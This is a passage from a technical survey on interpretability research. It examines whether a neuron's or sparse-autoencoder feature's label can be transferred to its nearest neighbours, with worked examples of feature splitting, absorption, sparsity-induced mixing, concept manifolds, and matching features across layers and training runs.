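Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure depends on how much weak firing one counts and what one treats as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata attributes much of what looks like a mixture of unrelated functions to neurons gradually extending an existing function. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

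That example also shows why label transfer may fail even when a neuron has one main job. The neuron could be similar to a spelling neuron because of "iy" and to a home-repair neuron because of "do it yourself". Its history explains why "iy" and "do it yourself" belong together, but the two neighbors would still have little in common.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is compatible with a neuron firing on many unrelated inputs, because it adds the same vector w, multiplied by its activation, whatever the input. For example, one of their neurons adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author. Its nearest neighbors by firing could include a neuron for security software and one for the Bible. The neuron's own automated label doesn't mention John,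 and neither neighbor's label would need to.

The John neuron also shows why sign matters. Its only relevant activations are negative, so it adds −w. A researcher who searched for neurons with output vectors close to w would find ones that push the model away from "John", unless those neurons also fire negatively.

Shone and Dunlap read what a vector contributes using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a model's internal directions into words. The lens averages estimates from many positions in text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. This noise could hide a second concept or suggest one that isn't there, so the 1% figure depends partly on the lens.

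Other recent work supports a return to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues on theoretical grounds that representing extra concepts everywhere would create too much interference, and that the need for compression is greater in the vector passed between layers than in the neurons. If so, comparing neurons by their firing may be cleaner than comparing them by their output vectors, which all share that more compressed space.

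### Criticism of the reassessment

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria for a unit with one meaning, including that it fires on coherent inputs, has a short description and plays a single causal role. The John neuron fails the first but arguably meets the third. Cammarata's 90%, the 1% from Shone and Dunlap and the modes of Tigges and colleagues therefore measure different things, and none of them measures the probability that a copied label will be correct.

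*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, the main directions of variation in the activations were easier to understand than individual neurons and gave a more complete account of the network. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this result doesn't contradict the claim that newer designs have cleaner neurons.

The choice of text may matter more. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which documents the Goodfire results are based on, and proposes tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Two neurons that fire together on ordinary text could fire differently on inputs like these, and a reader couldn't tell this from their labels.

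inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the claim that models rely on few neurons at a time. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model at the cost of a 2.9% rise in its prediction error. With the same allowance across 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This doesn't show that any single neuron has several jobs, but it does mean that each label explains a smaller part of what a large model is doing.

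The model Tigges and colleagues tested is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. The same inneratom-ai study also found that, in two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted tokens. A neuron that receives mostly code will seem to be about code, and so will its neighbors in the same expert. It is unclear whether this applies to the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

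### What changes for a copied label

If Cammarata's estimate is right and the two poles in a pair are independent, each pole has one main function in about 81% of pairs. The three-neuron problem would then be much rarer than researchers feared in 2023. The true figure for neighbors could be lower, since mixed neurons can be close to several groups at once and may be overrepresented in lists of neighbors.

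Copying a neuron's label to its neighbors also works better when the label is more accurate. Tigges and colleagues report that a judge given one of their neuron descriptions could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on both what makes them fire and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

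Two neurons that each have a single function can still have different functions. GPT-2 has near-duplicate neurons for different forms of a word. Each would count as having a single function, but a label copied from one to another could be wrong about capital letters or word boundaries. Testing the label against random text would rarely reveal the mistake.

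## What neighboring features in a learned dictionary share

Features in an SAE's dictionary also come in groups that share a subject and differ in detail. Researchers understand the reasons better than they do for neurons because they choose the SAE's training objective, which is to reconstruct the model's activations with as little feature activity as possible. This objective can produce features with similar directions by splitting a broad feature into narrower ones, or by making a specific feature activate in place of a general one on some inputs. It can also blend concepts that tend to occur together, or give each feature one range of a graded concept. These cases can look alike in a list of nearest neighbors, but a label copied from a neighbor fails differently in each.

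### Splitting

Feature splitting has the longest history. Bricken and colleagues saw a base64 feature split into three when their dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 features, and into many more at 16,384.

Their features for technical writing show how this affects labels. The smallest dictionary has a feature that fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and promotes general continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". The largest dictionary has narrower versions. One promotes "dataset" and "classifier" in text about machine learning, another promotes "quotient" and "subgroup" in abstract algebra, and another promotes "gauge" and "Lagrangian" in gravitational physics.

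A good label for one of these features has to name its field, which its neighbors don't share. The label "'the' in technical writing" would be true of all these features, but anyone using it to predict firing would expect the narrow ones to fire on the same tokens. Copying "'the' in machine learning text" to the physics feature would be worse, because it would be wrong about nearly every passage where that feature fires.

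To trace the splits, Bricken and colleagues computed the cosine between each pair of features' activations using only the tokens on which one feature fires, repeated this with the other feature's tokens, and kept the higher value. They linked pairs that scored above about 0.4. Suppose a broad feature fires on 1,000 tokens and a narrow one on 100 of those, always at the same strength. The cosine is only 0.32 over all tokens, but 1 over the narrow feature's tokens. The measure is therefore good at linking a narrow feature to a broad one, but two narrow features that never fire together still score zero.

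The links didn't form a tree, because features both split and merged as the dictionary grew. A narrow feature may therefore have two broad relatives, and a label copied from either would be incomplete.

The detail that separates a feature from its neighbors is sometimes hard to guess even from the feature's own examples. The base64 feature for encoded readable text at first seemed to follow no rule. Its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, hinted at the pattern, and Bricken and colleagues confirmed it by decoding the feature's top examples. The labels of its two neighbors, about letters and digits, would not have suggested looking for this.

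Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of very specific features, and that the features in smaller dictionaries summarize groups of them. If so, the label of a feature in a small dictionary is a reasonable summary of a group of features in a larger one. The conjecture also implies that a feature with a single clear meaning in one dictionary may turn out to be a mixture of more specific features in a larger one.

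### Neighborhoods by topic

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked at neighborhoods in three much larger dictionaries, which they trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They measured the closeness of two features by the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors.

The features closest to a Golden Gate Bridge feature concern other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park are farther away, and features for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, are farther still. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary also splits into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Templeton and colleagues conclude that distance between decoder directions roughly tracks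 how related the concepts are.

The evidence for this comes from three neighborhoods that the researchers chose, and they didn't test how well a neighbor's label predicts when a feature fires. This evidence supports giving a feature the same topic as its neighbor, but not the same label. For example, "Alcatraz" would be a bad label for the bridge feature, but "San Francisco landmarks" would be a fair start.

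Even the topic inferred from a feature's neighbors can be wrong. Most neighbors of a feature for immunology concern immune disorders, infectious diseases, organs or vaccines, but a separate cluster concerns immunity in legal and social settings. A researcher who named the whole neighborhood "the immune system" would mislabel that cluster. The neighborhood of a feature for inner conflict has no clean clusters. One part concerns tradeoffs, opposing principles and legal conflict, and a distant part concerns guilt and reluctance.

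A dictionary may also lack the neighbor that would have supplied the right label. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The smallest dictionary has no such group, and its features closest to where the group would be don't seem related to earthquakes. Someone who labeled a new earthquake feature from its best match in the smallest dictionary would therefore get an unrelated label.

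Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary becomes more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training data reaches slightly less than one divided by the number of features that ever fire. By this rough rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion such features. Even the largest of the three dictionaries had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all. The nearest neighbor of a borough feature may therefore be another borough or something much more general, depending on which boroughs have features.

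### A general feature that goes silent

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that, in real dictionaries, a feature for words starting with S may fire on most of those words but not on "short", even though it should fire whenever a feature for "short" does. They call this absorption because the more specific feature has taken over the general one's role on that word.

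Absorption saves activity. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction f₁ and "short" by a direction f₂, both of length 1 and at right angles. On most S words the activation is f₁, and on "short" it is f₁ + f₂. A dictionary with one feature for each direction has to fire both on "short", for a total activation of 2. Now give the "short" feature the decoder direction f₁ + f₂. It can rebuild the activation by itself, for a total of 1. (If decoder directions must have length 1, it has to fire at 1.41, which is still less than 2.)

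The general feature also has to stay silent on "short", which its encoder can achieve by pointing along f₁ − f₂:

on other S words: (f₁ − f₂) · f₁ = 1

on "short": (f₁ − f₂) · (f₁ + f₂) = 0

Chanin and colleagues prove that the saving grows steadily between no absorption and full absorption. Let δ run from 0 to 1 as the "short" feature takes over more of f₁, let P be the probability of "short", and let R be the probability of any other S word. The average total activation of the two features is then

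P(2 − δ) + R

The activity penalty falls as δ rises, while reconstruction stays perfect. Training with this penalty will therefore favor absorption whenever one concept always comes with another.

In this example, the two features have a decoder cosine of 0.71, so each would probably rank high among the other's neighbors. Their encoder cosine is −0.71, and they never fire together, so a search for features that fire wherever the "short" feature does would miss the general feature, even though its concept includes the specific one.

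The researchers found a real case in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, using one of Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope dictionaries. Feature 6510 looks like a detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). It fires on several S words but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. The researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off one feature at a time. Feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of its decoder direction that represents "starts with S" before switching the feature off.

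Suppose a text has 1,000 words starting with S, of which 50 are "short", and the general feature fires only on the other 950. The label "words starting with S" correctly predicts the general feature's firing on 95% of the 1,000 words. If it is copied to the "short" feature, it is correct on only 5%. If the label "the word 'short'" is copied to the general feature, it predicts firing on the 50 tokens where the feature doesn't fire, and on none of the 950 where it does. Without absorption, the general feature would also fire on those 50 tokens, so the label would be right about them.

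Absorption can also make a good label score poorly. If a researcher tests "words starting with S" on 50 passages where the general feature fires and 50 where the "short" feature fires without it, the label will predict firing on all 100 and score 50%, the same as guessing. The label does omit an exception, but this test greatly exaggerates how often that matters.

Reading a feature's neighbors won't reliably reveal its exceptions. The decoder direction of feature 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, which compensates. If the two features shared only their "starts with S" component, their decoder cosine would be about 0.07, less than the roughly 0.09 that a typical feature's nearest neighbor would reach by chance in a dictionary of this size. The feature responsible for an exception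 could therefore be far down the list of neighbors.

Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data in which the general concept varied in strength, with these results:

| Strength of general concept | Strength of specific concept | General feature's activation | Specific feature's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
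| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

If any activation above zero counts as firing, the two features fire together in the second and third rows, even though the general feature is nearly off. A threshold of a fifth of the feature's maximum activation would exclude at least the third row. The choice of threshold therefore partly determines whether the general feature seems to contain the specific one.

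Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts it, since it includes a case only if the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

Some splits have no hidden exceptions. In layer 0 of the same model, one feature fires on tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with capital "L". Copying a label from one to the other would get the case wrong, but the rule that divides them is simple and clear from their own examples. With absorption, the exceptions look arbitrary to anyone who studies only the general feature.

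Zhang and Wang describe a related pattern they call feature sharding, in which two features write in nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. They measured one example, the features for "the" and "whose". They also imagine a dictionary with no single feature for color but several that each respond to color in a particular context, such as a certain grammatical role. A label copied from one of these features to another would correctly identify color but give the wrong context. Unlike in absorption, neither feature is the general one, so neither label covers both.

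### Neighbors from the wrong sparsity setting

Some features are close because training has mixed other concepts into both of them. Anyone training an SAE has to choose its L0, the average number of features active on each token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that training with a different one corrupts the features. Many researchers have instead treated the choice as a matter of taste, trading sparsity against accuracy.

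They demonstrated this on artificial data with five known concepts, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. The fifth concept tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct answer but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that answer, and the features for the first four concepts each took on some of the fifth's direction. When the researchers instead made the fifth concept tend to be absent when the others were present, the four features took on a negative amount of its direction.

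An SAE with too few active features can't represent every concept that is present. If one concept usually comes with another, adding a little of the second concept's direction to the first concept's feature reduces the average error. In a larger example with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average, an SAE restricted to five active features had a mean squared error of 2.73. A dictionary with exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88 under the same restriction, so better reconstruction is not evidence of better features.

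Mixing also affects who is whose neighbor. Suppose features for French poetry and gardening are unrelated, but both concepts are rare in text about Harry Potter. If each feature takes on −0.3 of the Harry Potter direction, their decoder cosine rises from 0 to

0.3² / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.08

One shared concept barely changes the cosine, but ten mixed in at the same strength would raise it to 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. The mixing can be positive or negative, as long as the sign is the same in both features. Two features can therefore become neighbors because their concepts are absent from the same kinds of text, in which case knowing one feature's label would not help infer the other's.

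Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this effect as a diagnostic. They average the absolute decoder cosine over all pairs of features, expecting the average to be lowest when features mix least. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. They then trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The average cosine rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built on a few features also performed best near that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their neighbor lists may include features that are close because of mixing.

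Lim and colleagues also report that decoder similarity within a dictionary fell as they raised the number of active features from 64 to 256. This fits the account, but the comparison is confounded because 69% of the features in the last dictionary never fired.

The average covers about 537 million pairs in a dictionary of 32,768 features, so it could rise without much change in the features' nearest neighbors. It is also an uncertain guide to the right L0, since in one Gemma layer it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

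There may be no single right L0. In the absorption study, the cleanest first-letter features in Gemma-2-2B came from dictionaries with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, well below 200. The two studies used different dictionaries and tasks, which may explain the difference, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that one L0 can be too low for some features and too high for others. If so, a dictionary can contain both trustworthy and mixed neighborhoods, and its average cosine won't distinguish them.

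### Pieces of one concept

Concepts such as temperature, color or the day of the week have many values, and models often represent them along a curve or surface, called a concept manifold, rather than as a single direction that is present or absent. In 2024, Engels, Michaud and colleagues clustered features by decoder cosine similarity and found a circle for the days of the week. Bhalla and colleagues found similar shapes for temperature, color and age in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the model's activation along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday, its predictions changed smoothly, so the model appears to use the shape.

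A dictionary can represent a circle in two ways. It can use four features that point right, up, left and down, and combine two of them to reach any point in between. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, because a small fixed group of features accounts for the whole shape. Or the dictionary can place many features around the circle, each of which fires only near its own position. They call this tiling.

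Decoder cosine is a poor guide in either case. In the group of four, the features are at right angles or opposite, so none looks related to the rest. Adjacent tiles have high cosine, but distant tiles do not. Suppose seven features for the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. The table shows their cosines, first for the circle alone and then with an added shared "day of the week" component as large as the circle's radius.

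| Days apart | Circle alone | With a shared component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.05 |

Even with the shared component, the features for Monday and Thursday look unrelated. A clustering algorithm might still group all seven days by linking each day to the next. Someone who looked only at Monday's closest neighbors would find Sunday and Tuesday, which correctly suggest that the feature represents a day of the week, but not that the day is Monday.

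In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two. They trained SAEs of five designs and chose, for each concept, the features that best reconstructed its shape. Reconstruction kept improving as they added features, well beyond the number that capture would need. Different features covered different parts of the shape, but they also overlapped and repeated each other. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, as opposed to shattering, where the pieces barely overlap.

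How an SAE splits a shape among its features also seems to depend on sparsity. Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained SAEs with different numbers of active features. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with many more, they became diluted. Whether two features for parts of the same concept fire together or separately can therefore depend on how the SAE was trained.

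The pieces don't always match the divisions a person would choose. When representing calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features that respond to a decade and others that respond to a final digit, and so fire on every tenth year. Suppose an unlabeled feature fires on 1977, 1987 and 1997, and its neighbor is labeled "the 1980s". Copying that label would correctly identify the feature as responding to years, including 1987, but would miss 1977 and 1997 and wrongly predict firing on the rest of the 1980s.

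Bhalla and colleagues conclude that only the whole group has geometric meaning, and that looking at single directions can suggest a meaning that isn't there. That is too strong for labeling, since "fires on Wednesday" can be a good description of when a feature fires. But a label for one feature in the group should include both the concept and the part of its range that the feature covers, and a neighbor can supply only the concept.

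### How close the nearest neighbors are

If dictionaries tile shapes finely, many features should have a nearest neighbor pointing in almost the same direction. The cosine between adjacent features on a circle is 0.71 with eight evenly spaced features and 0.97 with 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) looked for this pattern in real dictionaries in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*.

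They worried that fine tiling would waste features. In a simulation where adding features for one very common concept always helped, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million distinct concepts. A feature in such a dictionary could have thousands of neighbors that differ from it only slightly.

They didn't see this in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Nearest neighbors were much closer than random directions would be, but few had extremely high cosines. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbor. The researchers examined these features in a dictionary of about 262,000, and every nearest neighbor was dead, meaning it never fired in over 250 million tokens.

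Many of the live features in these pairs fire on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE began to tile some shape for digits and letters, and training then switched off one feature in each pair to reduce activity, but they have no firm explanation. The highest decoder cosines in that dictionary link live features to dead ones, which have no firing to describe. Anyone who searches by decoder cosine should therefore remove dead features first, especially in large dictionaries. About 65% of features were dead in the 34-million-feature dictionary from Claude 3 Sonnet.

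The result was different for the image model InceptionV1. In a dictionary of 7,680 features, a meaningful fraction had a nearest neighbor with a very high cosine. This could be fine tiling or duplication. The SAE's training penalized the sum of all activations, so two identical features firing at 0.5 incurred the same penalty as one firing at 1. The distinction matters less than usual for labeling, because a neighbor's label is exactly right for a duplicate and only slightly off for an adjacent tile. Comparing when the two features fire would help tell the cases apart. The contrast with Gemma may come from the SAE design, which also differs, rather than from anything about images.

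A dictionary can have manifolds even if none of its features have very high cosines with each other. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points also varied in strength, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features after only about two per dimension. These features probably point in opposite directions along each axis, like the group of four on the circle. Their cosines with each other would then be low or negative, so a search for close neighbors would not group them.

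Some features also have more close neighbors than others. Zhang and Wang ranked features by their average share of total activation and counted each feature's neighbors with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many such neighbors as the average active feature. The features that contribute most to an explanation of the model are therefore the most likely to have a neighbor whose meaning an interpreter might be tempted to copy.

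### Finding the pieces by how they fire

When features fire may help identify the pieces of a concept if their directions can't. In the nine-feature comparison by Bhalla and colleagues, Ising couplings and conditional co-activation recovered the groups for colors, days and temperature, but decoder cosine and Pearson correlation did not. The researchers classed the fifth measure, pointwise mutual information, as neither a success nor a failure.

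The researchers started from concepts they already knew about and used labeled examples to choose the top three features for each. The nine features form only 36 pairs, nine of them within a group, and they judged the results from the pattern in a grid of similarities. Three features can't cover the seven days of the week unless some respond to several days. The test shows that decoder cosine can miss a real group, but it gives little idea of how often.

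Features for different parts of one concept can exclude each other for two reasons. A token usually names only one day, so features for different days have few chances to fire together. And if one feature already describes the current value well, firing a second adds activity but improves accuracy little. Positive Ising couplings within a group therefore suggest capture, and strongly negative ones suggest shattering.

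The nine features can't all be mutually exclusive, though. If they never fired together, conditional co-activation would be zero within groups as well as between them, and it could not have found the groups. Its success suggests that many of the chosen features overlap, which fits the finding of dilution. Pearson correlation also reflects overlap, so its failure is harder to explain. It may have failed because it also depends on activation strength. As a value moves from one feature's range into another's, the first feature weakens while the second strengthens, which lowers their correlation even where both are active.

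Exclusion is also difficult to detect in ordinary text. Suppose features for Monday and Tuesday each fire on one token in 10,000. In 10 million tokens, each fires 1,000 times, but two unrelated features this rare would overlap on only 0.1 tokens on average. Finding no overlap is therefore very little evidence that they exclude each other. The expected overlap between unrelated features would reach ten tokens only in a text of about a billion tokens.

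Zero overlap is much stronger evidence that two features are related when the text is chosen to test this. Among 7,000 tokens that name a day, two unrelated features that each fire on 1,000 would share about 143 by chance, so an overlap of zero would be very unlikely. But a researcher would have to suspect that the features concern days before choosing that text.

A strongly negative coupling can also have more than one meaning. It could link the features for Monday and Tuesday, or it could link "starts with S" to a "short" feature that fires in its place on the word "short". Copying the Monday label to the Tuesday feature gets the subject right but the day wrong. In the other case, "starts with S" is a true description of the word "short", but the label "short" is wrong for every word the general feature fires on. A researcher has to read examples from both features to know which case applies.

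Newer methods try to avoid the search by learning groups of directions from the start. Block-sparse featurizers switch whole groups on or off, and the amount of each direction in an active group describes a position on a shape. But *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that a group with enough room for a concept won't necessarily learn it, so it uses annotated objects during training to encourage this. In its examples, groups selected from three comparison methods mixed unrelated regions, so two directions in the same learned group may need different labels.

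## Neighbors in other layers and other training runs

A feature's neighbors in its own dictionary are mostly different features, because training discourages duplicates within a dictionary. It doesn't discourage them across dictionaries, so a dictionary trained on the next layer, from another random start or on another model may contain the same feature, and the feature's label could then carry over unchanged. But the other dictionary may also have no true counterpart.

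### From one layer to the next

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so that output stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. A feature can therefore appear almost unchanged in several layers. Balcells and colleagues looked for such features in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They computed similarities over 10 million tokens for about 6.6 billion pairs of features in adjacent layers, with 24,576 features per layer.

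They count a feature as passed on if at least one feature in the next layer correlates with it at 0.95 or more, a cut-off they chose by comparing labels. By this standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. Most features therefore have no near-copy in an adjacent layer whose label could be reused.

The panic feature does persist across layers, with correlations of 0.97 or more between successive layers. GPT-3.5 labeled its six versions separately, and the labels refer in turn to panic and anxiety, intense fear or alarm, the word "panic", fear or distress, urgency or crisis, and the concept of panic. The feature's firing changes so little between layers that most of this drift probably comes from the labeling, rather than from the model turning a feeling into a word and then into a crisis. One well-tested label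 would probably describe all six versions better than six labels written independently.

In other cases, a label copied to a later layer is too broad because the later feature is more specialized. Balcells and colleagues grouped features across layers by necessity, which is high when an earlier feature fires nearly every time a later one does. In one group, a layer 2 feature responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a layer 4 feature responds mainly to evidence in court. In another, a feature for "special" in several contexts is followed by one for "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials. A group based on correlation mixed two names, Allen and Adams, so features grouped across layers may not even share a topic.

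When a feature has no counterpart in the next layer, that layer's SAE may have missed it. To check, Balcells and colleagues measured how much of the SAE's reconstruction error lay along the missing feature's direction. They found no sign of the missing features there and suggest that these features had split or merged. The check assumes that a feature keeps its direction from layer to layer, so it could miss one whose direction changed.

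They also tested whether similar features affect each other. For each similarity measure, they sampled feature pairs across the whole range of similarity, switched off the earlier feature and recorded the average change in the later one. The effect tended to grow with similarity, but only weakly, especially for Jaccard overlap. The test can also miss real causes, because if two earlier features can each activate the same later one, switching off either alone may change nothing.

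A weak causal link between two features is not necessarily a problem for labeling them. Two features that detect the word "panic" deserve the same label, even if neither affects the other.

### Matching layers by weights alone

Computing billions of correlations is expensive. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, avoid this by comparing only decoder directions. For a feature with direction f at the output of a layer, they find its best match in each of three other dictionaries. One covers the residual stream before the layer, and the others cover the outputs of the layer's two components: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP, which contains the neurons. The score for each dictionary P is the highest cosine it offers:

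s(P) = max over k of cos(f, dₖ)

The three scores suggest where the feature came from.

| Score for the previous residual stream | Score for the MLP or attention | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Passed on from the layer before |
| High | High | Passed on and processed in this layer |
| Low | High | New in this layer |
| Low | Low | Cosine gives no explanation |

Repeating the search layer by layer produces a chain of matches that Laptev and colleagues call a flow graph. Individual links can be weak. In a graph for a particle physics feature in Gemma-2-2B, one feature in layer 7 has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with its best match in layer 6, which concerns dark matter. The layer 7 feature's best match in the MLP has a cosine similarity of 0.82 and concerns datasets and measurements. A researcher who copied labels along the residual stream would label the layer 7 feature "dark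 matter", even though the meaning probably changed between the two layers.

Laptev and colleagues tested the matches by checking which of a feature's three predecessors were active when it fired. The scores differed between features that fired with a residual predecessor and those that fired with an MLP predecessor, as expected from the table. But in Gemma the most common case was that none of the three was active, so a label copied from any of them would not have predicted the feature's firing on those tokens. Laptev and colleagues suggest that some of these features fire sporadically or that the matching is wrong.

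Another test was to remove predecessors and check whether the later feature stopped activating. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so the ranking by cosine similarity is informative about causal effect. In most cases, though, the feature stopped activating only when all its active predecessors were removed.

The dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B may be unusually easy to match. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They made this point about an earlier study that matched adjacent layers, but it may also apply to Laptev and colleagues, who used the same collection for the residual stream and the MLP. Laptev and colleagues also saw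 a broadly similar pattern in a collection for Llama, although the groups there were slightly harder to tell apart.

In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) had a language model caption the two features in each match separately and judge whether the captions agreed. Their matching method produced more pairs with agreeing captions than the alternatives, which were less accurate when the layers were far apart. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train each layer's features to predict those of the next layer. In eight language models, features trained this way corresponded more closely between adjacent layers than features from comparable dictionaries did.

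### Causes that don't resemble their effects

A feature can also arise from a combination of earlier features without looking like any of them. Droste and colleagues searched for such combinations between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. They looked for triples in which a feature s already in the residual stream and a feature u in the MLP's output together predict a target feature t after the layer. Their score compares the target's average activation when both are active with what each predicts alone:

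(E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]) / (standard deviation of t)

They then removed u's contribution on tokens where both s and u were active. They counted the transition as strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 met this threshold. In 88.0% of these, the target had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with both s and u, and in 62.1% both cosines were below 0.4.

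Suppose, for example, that the target fires when the activation's component along a direction t of length 1 exceeds 1. Features s and u each add a vector of length 3 that has a cosine of 0.2 with t, so each contributes 0.6. Neither is enough alone, but together they contribute 1.2 and the target fires. Removing u stops it from firing, although both cosines are only 0.2. If s responded to the word "bank" and u to text about rivers, the target might respond to riverbanks, and neither label would describe it fully.

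A high cosine was still a useful sign of a strong transition. Among triples where u and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% of transitions were strong, compared with 14.5% overall. The score also favors targets that respond to a combination, so the search may have found an unusually large share of low-cosine cases.

The result was weaker in Gemma-3-4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the 12,139 strong transitions. Ranking triples by the cosine between u and the target would have recovered 68.2% of those transitions, compared with 13.8% for the cosine between s and the target.

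These figures measure how many causal links a cosine search would miss, not how often a close match has the wrong label, since a cause and its effect can mean different things. For example, a feature for opening quotation marks may help activate a feature for reported speech, but the two should have different labels. The 88.0% figure does show that, when transferring labels, we can't assume a feature's nearest match in the previous layer is where it came from.

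### Training the same dictionary again

Comparing two training runs on the same layer avoids the problem of directions changing between layers. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired features one to one to maximize the average cosine, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

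Separate training runs shared only 42% of features in a dictionary of about 33,000 for Pythia-160M, and 30% in one of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Among nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and those with more active features, and higher after longer training. It was also higher for SAEs that penalize total activation than for TopK SAEs.

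Paulo and Belrose give examples of how labels compare at different levels of similarity. The numbers in parentheses are the labels' detection scores.

| Cosine between the features | Label in one run | Label in the other run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |
| 0.75 | Percent signs after numbers (0.95) | Percent signs after numbers (0.97) |
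| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country name in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | A few characters inside a longer word, often not English (0.56) |

Only the upper two pairs could exchange labels. But Paulo and Belrose picked close pairs in which both labels scored well and distant pairs in which only one did, so the table can't show how often each outcome occurs. The second labels in the lower rows scored low, so they may not describe their own features accurately.

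The Supreme Court feature has a good label even though it has no counterpart in the other run. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. A missing match is therefore a poor reason to discard a label, and a good score is little evidence that the feature would appear in another run.

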